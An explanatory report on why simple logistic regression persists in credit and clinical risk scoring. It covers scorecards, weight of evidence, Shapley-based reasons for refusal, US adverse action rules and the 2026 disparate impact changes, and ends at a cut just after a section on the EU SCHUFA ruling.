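# Transparency rules and the continued use of simple regression in clinical and credit risk models

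## How a regression risk score works and what transparency can mean

A risk score is a number that ranks people by their estimated probability of an outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or having a heart attack. Banks use risk scores when deciding whom to lend to, and hospitals use them when weighing an operation against a less invasive treatment. Many of these scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up a person's characteristics, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Joseph Berkson introduced its central quantity, the logit, in 1944, and David Cox set out the method's use for yes-or-no outcomes in 1958. Logistic regression became the default in consumer credit by the 1990s, and according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since. In heart surgery, EuroSCORE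 II, which was built on more than 22,000 patients in 43 countries, and the mortality score of the American Society of Thoracic Surgeons are also logistic regressions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons still rely on these two scores, although many studies report that newer methods predict better.

A common explanation for why lenders and hospitals still use regression is that the law demands transparency and regression is transparent. Specialists tend to give other reasons as well. *findr* (2026), a paper on credit models, attributes the method's long use to its being probabilistic, auditable and easy to communicate. The online textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* adds that a 1% gain in accuracy often doesn't justify the extra governance work that a more complex model requires. Of these reasons,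 auditability may be a legal demand, ease of communication may be only a convenience, and the governance work comes partly from rules.

Not every lender uses regression. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, describes workshops with 13 banks in which models based on decision trees were the main type of AI used for credit scoring. The supervisors chose those banks because they had already reported using AI, so the sample doesn't show how common such models are, only that some supervised European banks use them.

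### From inputs to a probability

Logistic regression works with odds. If 10 of 100 borrowers default, the probability of default is 0.10 and the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, can take any value, positive or negative, which makes it a convenient quantity to build from a sum. Writing p for the probability of default and x₁ to xₖ for the inputs, the model is

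ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

The numbers b₁ to bₖ are the coefficients, and b₀ is a constant. A computer chooses them to make the outcomes in past cases as probable as possible under the model. Each coefficient means the same thing whatever the values of the other inputs. For example, one more unit of x₁ adds b₁ to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e^b₁, which statisticians call the odds ratio.

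Suppose a lender uses three inputs: card utilisation (the share of the credit limit that the applicant has drawn, in percent), months since the last missed payment, and the age of the oldest account in years. The coefficients here are invented:

log-odds of default = −2.5 + 0.02 × utilisation − 0.03 × months − 0.08 × years

An applicant has drawn 60% of the limit, last missed a payment 20 months ago and opened the oldest account 10 years ago. The sum is −2.5 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −2.7, which gives a default probability of 6.3%. Ten more percentage points of utilisation would multiply the odds of default by e^0.2, or 1.22. A further year without a missed payment would multiply them by e^−0.36, or 0.70.

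### From a probability to points

Lenders usually turn the log-odds into a points total, with higher totals for safer applicants:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repaying)

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

The division by ln 2 is there because doubling the odds always adds ln 2, about 0.693, to their logarithm. If the lender wants 20 points to stand for a doubling, the factor is 20 / 0.693 = 28.85. If it also wants a score of 600 to mean odds of 30 to 1, the offset must be 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or 501.9. The applicant's log-odds of repaying are +2.7, the default figure with its sign reversed, so the score is 501.9 + 28.85 × 2.7, about 580. Because the whole calculation is a sum, the points split exactly by input:

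| Input | Applicant | Effect on log-odds of default | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and offset | – | −2.5 | 574.0 |
| Card utilisation | 60% | +1.2 | −34.6 |
| Months since last missed payment | 20 | −0.6 | +17.3 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 years | −0.8 | +23.1 |
| Total | | −2.7 | 579.8 |

If the applicant paid the card down to 25% of the limit, the log-odds of default would fall by 0.7. The odds of repaying would roughly double, from 15:1 to 30:1, and the score would reach 600.

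The scale is a convention. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* sets a score of 600 at odds of 50 to 1, so the same applicant, with the same risk, would score 565. Readers also can't tell from a familiar three-digit score which method produced it, since *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) converts the output of machine-learning models to the same kind of scale.

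### Bins and weight of evidence

The invented model has an obvious gap. An applicant who has never missed a payment has no "months since the last missed payment" to enter. Credit analysts get round this, and several other problems, by cutting each input into ranges, or bins, with a separate bin for missing values. They then replace the raw value with the bin's weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all repayers who fall in the bin / share of all defaulters who fall in the bin)

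Suppose a lender has records of 9,500 borrowers who repaid and 500 who defaulted. The bin for utilisation above 80% holds 10% of the repayers (950) and 30% of the defaulters (150), so its weight of evidence is ln(0.10 / 0.30) = −1.10. A value of zero would mean average risk. Some authors use the opposite sign. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show that the weight of evidence equals the log-odds of repaying inside the bin minus the log-odds of repaying in the whole population. The transformed input is therefore already in log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds its terms.

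The regression then needs only one coefficient per input instead of one per bin. With 20 inputs of eight bins each, that means 20 coefficients instead of 160, which helps a lender with a new product and perhaps 10,000 past customers. Each bin's points are its weight of evidence multiplied by the input's coefficient and by the factor, and the table of these points is a scorecard.

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. One includes a rule that a loan officer could apply by hand. A borrower gets 8 points for having no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years, loses 13 for one such payment, and loses 28 for two or more.

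### What a sum of weighted inputs leaves out

In the three-input model, going from 0% to 10% utilisation adds as much to the log-odds as going from 80% to 90%. If people who never use their cards are riskier than people who use them a little, a straight line cannot represent that. An analyst can fix this by hand, either by adding a squared term or by splitting utilisation into bins, each with its own points.

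Analysts often give up part of that freedom by imposing a monotonic constraint, which requires that predicted risk only rise, or only fall, as an input increases. Poretschkin and Naeven describe this as established good practice, not a regulatory requirement. They also note a customary exception for values of zero, because applicants without loans have little repayment history, and accounts with very low utilisation can carry higher risk. So some of the simplicity of a working scorecard comes from professional habit rather than from the law.

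Interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, are harder to model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of 85% utilisation, which has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file without delinquency as in a two-year file with recent late payments. A scorecard therefore makes the same deduction for both borrowers, even though high utilisation might be harmless for the first and alarming for the second. The analyst can add a product of two inputs to the formula, but has to think of the pair first, and there are 45 possible pairs among ten inputs and 4,950 among a hundred.

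Gradient boosting can fit curves and interactions that nobody specified. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everybody. It then grows a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the errors in that prediction, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and grows another tree on the errors that remain. This continues for hundreds of rounds. A tree that checks first for a recent missed payment and then, only for applicants who had one, checks credit utilisation has captured an interaction. The finished model may consist of 500 trees with eight end points each, or 4,000 numbers, which is too many for a loan officer to trace an applicant's score by hand.

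### Ranking and calibration

Whether the extra flexibility is worth having depends on how one measures accuracy, and two measures matter most here. AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people by risk. For example, a model might predict risks of 30% and 10% for two borrowers who later defaulted, and 20%, 5% and 4% for three who repaid. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

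The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing all five by 100 leaves it at 0.83, although the lender would then expect almost nobody to default. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about an ovarian cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Such a division would not change the model's AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would have a predicted risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

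Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and QRISK2 would select 110, so choosing the model by AUC alone would nearly double the number of men selected.

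A lender's scores depend on calibration. A score of 600 means 30 to 1 odds of repayment only if about one in 31 borrowers with that score defaults. Logistic regression has a small advantage here because its average predicted probability exactly equals the observed rate in the data used to fit it. That match can fail when a lender or hospital applies the model to different people. If the predictions are then consistently too high or too low, an analyst can often correct them by changing only b₀, which doesn't affect how the model ranks people.

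### Four demands under one name

There is no agreed definition of what it means to explain a model. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) collected several official ones in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. United States banking agencies ask how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wants people affected by a decision to be able to understand how it was reached. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far one can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Singh and colleagues heard in their workshops that banks' definitions differ too. The word "transparency" covers at least four different demands, and much of the confusion clears up if one asks who is supposed to understand what.

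The broadest transparency requirement is that the developer publish the formula. Outsiders can then recompute any score, test the model on their own data and look for errors or unfair treatment. The three-input model fits on one line, and the only drawback to publishing it is that the lender gives up secrecy. Long formulas can meet this requirement too. A developer could publish all 4,000 numbers of a boosted model, and anyone with a laptop could run it.

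A refused applicant wants only the reasons for one decision. United States lenders commonly give these as reason codes, short standard statements of the main factors that lowered the score. The points lost on each input depend on whom the applicant is compared with, even though regression seems the easiest case because its points are already split by input. The same formula can therefore give different correct answers for the applicant with 580 points. Compared with someone who has 30% utilisation, 60 months since a missed payment and a 12-year-old account, the applicant loses 35 points for the missed payment and 17 for utilisation. Compared with someone who has 20% utilisation, 24 months since a missed payment and a 12-year-old account, the applicant loses 3 points for the missed payment and 23 for utilisation.

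The main reason given for a score can also depend on the comparison group in flexible models. In a simulation with gradient boosting, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) examined an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation. Delinquency was the largest factor when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit became the largest when the comparison group was applicants who had passed with more similar payment histories, whose utilisation averaged 27%. Regression therefore makes each factor's contribution easy to calculate, but it does not settle which factors to give as reasons.

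Doctors and loan officers need to be able to check a recommendation before they act on it. They may know things that are not in the data, such as that a laboratory value is wrong or that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. To use that knowledge, they have to be able to see within a few minutes which inputs went into the score, which did not, and roughly how much each counted. A formula in a technical appendix does little for them if their screen shows only a number. A complex model could meet part of this need with a clear display of its inputs and their influence, depending on how much of the reasoning the professional must be able to follow independently.

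Supervisors who validate a model have more time and expertise, and they ask for more. The guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed call for documentation of a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and for an assessment by people who did not build it. The same paper cites guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors should receive fuller technical information than policyholders. Regression is convenient here because, barring a few degenerate cases, only one set of coefficients best fits a given dataset, so a validator who repeats the calculation should get the same model. A bank can also make gradient boosting repeatable by keeping the data, code and random settings. However, the validator cannot then judge by reading the model whether each effect makes sense, and must test for problems instead.

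### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Most of these disputes involve a distinction that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which provides other useful information about its output without necessarily revealing the mechanism. A person can read an interpretable model's formula or structure and follow it to the output. A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation run on a model too complex to read.

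The best-known post-hoc method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose that, relative to some comparison applicant, high utilisation alone would add 0.2 to the log-odds of default, a recent missed payment alone would add 0.3, and the two together add 1.1. If utilisation enters first, it is credited with 0.2 and the missed payment with the remaining 0.9. If the missed payment enters first, it is credited with 0.3 and utilisation with 0.8. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.5 for utilisation and 0.6 for the missed payment. These add up to 1.1, but neither figure appears in the model. In a plain regression, the order makes no difference once the comparison applicant is fixed, and the Shapley value is the coefficient times the difference in the input.

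Whoever computes the explanation must also decide how to treat an input that has not yet "entered", and the choice changes the numbers. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on the missing information. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, a default probability of 88%. Averaging the probabilities first gives 74%, or log-odds of 1.05. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations among the known weaknesses of these explanation techniques. These weaknesses are a serious objection where a rule requires the true reasons for a decision, but less so where a validator uses the explanations as one check among several.

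Regression is not automatically more transparent than more flexible models. Lipton distinguishes models that a person can step through in full from models whose separate parts each make sense, and argues that linear models can fail both tests. A model with thousands of inputs is too large for a person to step through, and heavily engineered inputs may mean nothing to the reader. Coefficients can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Some flexible models have parts that a person can inspect one at a time, such as additive models, which sum one learned curve per input.

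Simplicity is also different from disclosure. If the lender in the example kept its four numbers secret, applicants would know no more about its model than about a neural network. In a 2011 technical report that Lipton cites, Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Analysts who have the points table can read it easily, but a borrower who receives only the three-digit total cannot tell whether a points table or 500 decision trees produced it.

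## Reasons for refusal in United States lending

A lender in the United States that refuses an applicant cannot give a low score as the only reason. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and added a right to an explanation. *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), the act's text in the United States Code, entitles anyone subject to adverse action by a lender to a statement of the specific reasons. Adverse action means refusing or withdrawing credit, changing the terms of an existing account, or declining to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested.

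Congress wanted refused applicants to learn something useful. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history on what a notice might reveal. The examples are short residence in the area, a recent change of job and over-extended finances, all of which an applicant can learn without seeing a formula.

### What the notice must contain

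The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer finance, sets the details in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they request them in writing. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give reasons orally.

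The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but according to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

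Lenders must give accurate reasons for a refusal but need not explain them in detail. Under the CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it need not describe how or why any factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a real reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lawful notice can therefore consist of four short phrases that do not show how much each reason mattered or how close the applicant came to approval.

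The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report to disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors behind the score (United States Code, section 1681m). Another section of the Code defines key factors as everything that adversely affected the score "for the particular individual", in order of effect. The list is limited to four factors, but it must also include the number of recent credit enquiries if that was a key factor.

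A lender cannot give these key factors in place of its own reasons. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's credit score the most, but the lender refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low for the amount requested. The applicant should receive both the key factor, which is the card balances, and the specific reason, which is income.

### Models that the rules allow

Neither the Fair Credit Reporting Act nor the CFPB's Regulation B names a type of model. The Act defines a credit score as a number or category derived from a "statistical tool or modeling system" that predicts credit behaviour. Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction.

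Regulation B sets conditions for a system to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The developer must use data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, build the system to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, and validate it with accepted statistical methods. The lender must recheck it periodically. A gradient boosting model can satisfy all of these conditions. Their purpose is also narrower than their wording suggests, because they determine whether a lender may use age as a predictor. If a system fails them, it counts as "judgmental", and the lender may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. Even with a qualifying system, the lender may not count age against an applicant who is 62 or older.

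Regulation B also lets a loan officer refuse an applicant by personal judgement, provided that the stated reasons relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. Nobody can write out that judgement as an equation, so this permission is further evidence that the regulation does not require every lender to use a formula that people can read.

Someone at the lender has to understand the decision well enough to identify its principal reasons, but the applicant has to understand only those reasons.

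### Two lawful answers from one scorecard

The commentary describes two ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

Suppose the lender with the three-input model requires 600 points and refuses the applicant who has 580. In this invented example, applicants who only just pass have, on average, drawn 25% of their card limits, last missed a payment 22 months ago and have a 12-year-old account. Across all applicants, the averages are 40%, 50 months and 11 years.

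| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above 600 | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −34.6 | −14.4 | 20.2 | −23.1 | 11.5 |
| Months since last missed payment | +17.3 | +19.0 | 1.7 | +43.3 | 26.0 |
| Age of oldest account | +23.1 | +27.7 | 4.6 | +25.4 | 2.3 |
| Total score, with constant of 574.0 | 579.8 | 606.3 | 26.5 | 619.6 | 39.8 |

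If the lender gives two reasons, it will cite card utilisation and the age of the oldest account when it compares the applicant with borderline applicants, but the missed payment and card utilisation when it compares the applicant with all applicants. The missed payment is the main reason on one list and absent from the other, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

This happens because people who only just pass tend to have weaknesses too. In this example, most of them also missed a payment fairly recently, so the refused applicant differs from them much more in card utilisation than in how recently they missed a payment.

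The choice of comparison affects what the applicant is likely to do next. Paying the card down to 25% would raise the score to 600 at once, while waiting for the missed payment to age would take about two years to have the same effect. The borderline comparison gives more useful advice here, but the commentary allows both methods and does not require the advice to be useful. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not settle which method to use either, because it ranks key factors by their effect on the score without stating what the lender should compare the score with.

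### Reasons from a boosted model

Both methods rely on each factor having its own points. A boosted model does not give each factor separate points because one tree may use several inputs at once. Developers commonly use the Shapley values described earlier in place of points.

A model with two trees shows how the reasons then depend on the comparison group. The first tree adds nothing to the log-odds of default if the person has not missed a payment in the past two years. If they have, it adds 0.4 when card utilisation is 50% or less and 1.4 when it is higher. The second tree adds 0.3 for anyone with utilisation above 50%. The lender refuses anyone whose total exceeds 0.5.

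The refused applicant has a recent missed payment and 60% utilisation, for a total of 1.7. The lender compares this applicant with someone who passed, and scores two imaginary people who combine their characteristics:

| Person scored | Total |
|---|---|
| Passing applicant, with no recent missed payment and 25% utilisation | 0 |
| Passing applicant with the refused applicant's missed payment | 0.4 |
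| Passing applicant with the refused applicant's utilisation | 0.3 |
| Refused applicant | 1.7 |

Averaging over both orders of entry gives 0.9 for the missed payment (from 0.4 and 1.4) and 0.8 for utilisation (from 0.3 and 1.3), so the missed payment is the main reason.

Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with another person who passed, who also has a recent missed payment but only 25% utilisation and a total of 0.4. The two do not differ on missed payments, so utilisation accounts for the whole gap of 1.3. If half of the comparison group resembles each passing applicant, the average gaps are 0.45 for the missed payment and 1.05 for utilisation, and utilisation becomes the main reason for refusal.

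The shift occurs because anyone with a recent missed payment can pass this model only by having low utilisation. The more of these people the lender includes in the comparison group, the more the refused applicant's high utilisation stands out. In their October 2026 paper on conditional weight of evidence, Sudjianto and Burakov found the same kind of reversal, described earlier, in a simulated lender's applicants. Their procedure shows what a realistic version involves.

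They sorted the inputs into six groups, such as revolving credit, missed payments and the age of the credit file. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people whose estimated risk was at or just below the cutoff. Six groups can be combined in 64 ways, so each applicant required 3,200 calculations of the score, which a computer can do quickly. They chose the 50 either at random from those who had narrowly passed or by picking those whom the model's trees treated most like the applicant. The mathematics of Shapley values gives no reason to prefer either method.

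Card utilisation is calculated from the balance and the limit, so replacing only one of these three figures would create a record that no real person could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replaced all three together. Grouping them may show that revolving credit was the main reason for refusal, but not whether the lender should write "high utilisation", "high balance" or "low limit" in the notice. The Shapley values of the separate figures generally do not add up to the value for the group, so the lender cannot use their sum instead.

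### Evidence of risk and reasons for a score

The paper is mainly about a different quantity, conditional weight of evidence, which a lender could easily mistake for a reason for refusal. It measures how much one characteristic changes the estimated risk once the lender knows everything else in the file. Suppose people with a certain payment history, file age and other characteristics have a 10% probability of default, and learning about one applicant's card use raises it to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence for card use is ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

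Unlike the points in a scorecard, these values need not add up to the total. If a file records the same missed payment in two places, removing either record loses no information because the other remains. Each record therefore has conditional evidence of zero, even though the missed payment itself may be highly informative.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested several ways of estimating the quantity on five simulated datasets of 300,000 credit records each, for which they could calculate the right answer. The best method trained a second model to reproduce the boosted model's predicted probabilities without using the characteristic in question. It was more accurate than training separate models on actual defaults, provided that the boosted model was itself accurate. The researchers had also designed the data so that a younger credit file raised risk for people with utilisation below about 18% and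 lowered it for people above that level. The method detected this effect, which ordinary weight of evidence often missed.

The researchers built these interactions into the simulation, so the test shows that the method can find them but not how common they are among real borrowers. The legal point does not depend on how common they are. Once a lender knows an applicant's payment history, card use may add little information about the risk of default, yet the model may still deduct heavily for it. Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually scored, so card use belongs in the notice. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore conclude that conditional weight of evidence is not an adverse action reason.

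Off-the-shelf software can help lenders find the reasons for a refusal, but its accuracy varies. In 2022 FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University published tests of explanation tools from seven companies and of free open-source tools. They tested the tools on credit models that ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. They checked whether the inputs that a tool picked out drove the model's predictions, and whether different tools agreed. Some tools reliably identified important inputs even in the complex models, but no tool was best on every test, and the results depended on how people used the tools. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model and cannot assume that the tool is accurate because other lenders use it.

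### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

The CFPB addressed these models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, stated that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if it uses a complex algorithm, and that it could not be excused because it did not understand its own technology well enough to comply.

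Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it was not the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender regarded the profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either. The lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

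The shopping example had a precedent in a 2008 case, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. Lenders no longer had the agency's detailed examples and probably had less fear of enforcement, but their underlying duty remained. Circular 2023-03 stated that such circulars imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. Its main argument rested on the act and on the commentary to Regulation B. As of August 2026, the commentary still required lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored.

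An advisory opinion that the duty to give reasons also covers existing accounts was withdrawn the same day. The duty still applies to those accounts, because the act itself defines adverse action to include a change in the terms of an existing credit arrangement.

### The removal of disparate impact

A larger change came in 2026, but it concerned discrimination rather than explanations for refusal. Under disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", a lender can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group disproportionately and without adequate justification. The claimant does not have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. The earlier commentary warned that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged on this ground.

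Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 eliminating the disparate impact test from 21 July. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency had taken the position that the act does not allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that by the spring the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

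The effects test depends on a model's outcomes, so it never required the model to be readable. An investigator can compare approval rates between groups for any model, then ask whether a different model would serve the lender equally well with a smaller gap. Reading the formula may help the investigator find the input responsible for the gap, but the test does not require this. Removing the test therefore removes no transparency requirement. The removal may make flexible models more attractive, because a model with hundreds of inputs is more likely to contain some that act as substitutes for race, and lenders now face less federal scrutiny for using such inputs.

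The change may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

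The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits intentional discrimination, and state attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance law alongside the CFPB. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB cannot overturn that ruling by amending a regulation under a different act.

Some states have their own rules. In 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). These laws give lenders a reason to test any type of model for unequal results.

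### Whether the notices keep lenders on regression

The notice rules make regression convenient. A lender using a scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction, and a compliance officer can check the result with a calculator. A lender using a boosted model must choose explanation software, a comparison group and a way of grouping related inputs, and may have to defend all three choices in court. The lender may also add monotonic constraints to prevent a better payment record from lowering an applicant's score, so that it never has to give this as a reason for refusal.

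The commentary also leaves some legal uncertainty. It states that the regulation requires no particular method, but it describes other methods as acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it sets out. A lender cannot check this directly for a boosted model, because the model does not assign points to each factor. The lender's best argument is that Shapley values extend the same calculation, since they equal the shortfalls in the table above for the three-input regression. A lender that uses Shapley values with borderline applicants as the comparison group can therefore argue that it is following the commentary's method in the only form its model allows.

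Some companies have accepted the extra work. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans. In a 2017 letter, the CFPB told the company that its staff did not currently intend to recommend enforcement action over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter was mostly about discrimination, so it is weak evidence that Upstart's notices were adequate, but it shows that the agency knew a lender was using such a model and let it continue.

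VantageScore, which the three national credit bureaus own, used machine learning to develop the scorecards for people without recent credit activity in VantageScore 4.0, introduced in 2017. The algorithm helps the developers find useful patterns, and the finished scorecards still produce reasons in the usual way. This fits the claim that notices favour points tables, but it also shows that a points table need not come from an ordinary regression that an analyst specified by hand.

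The notice rules therefore make flexible models harder to use without prohibiting them. The rules apply to both online lenders and banks, so they cannot by themselves explain why one lender uses boosted trees and another keeps its scorecard. Banks must also satisfy supervisors who examine the whole model, which is much harder than finding four reasons for a refusal.

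## Germany's SCHUFA score and the European court rulings

A lender in the United States has to explain its own decision, but in Germany the score behind a refusal often comes from another company. SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, sells risk scores to banks, phone companies and shops. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by the federation of German consumer organisations. A bank that refuses someone over a SCHUFA score may not know how SCHUFA calculated it, and SCHUFA can say that the bank made the decision.

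A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. In 2018 OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in October 2021.

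### When a score is itself a decision

The dispute concerned two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 15 entitles people who are subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA therefore owed OQ this information only if it had itself made such a decision.

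The CJEU ruled against SCHUFA's position in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The scores also affected applicants, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, as the Wiesbaden court had found. The CJEU concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a client "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

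The judges also wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would then not have to explain its logic, and the bank could not do so because it generally does not have the information.

Whether a score meets this test depends on how clients use it. Article 22 covers even a regression with three inputs if banks nearly always follow its score, but it may not cover a neural network if loan officers often decide against its score. A bureau and its clients could therefore respond to the ruling by giving the score less influence, without changing the model. Some seem to have done so. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, told journalists in 2024 that demand for scores had not fallen but that a few clients had changed their procedures, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*.

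Once Article 22 applies, a score is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but doubted that it did, because the section regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German court but listed what an authorising law must provide, including "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A bureau can meet these conditions with regression or a more flexible model.

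### What an explanation must contain

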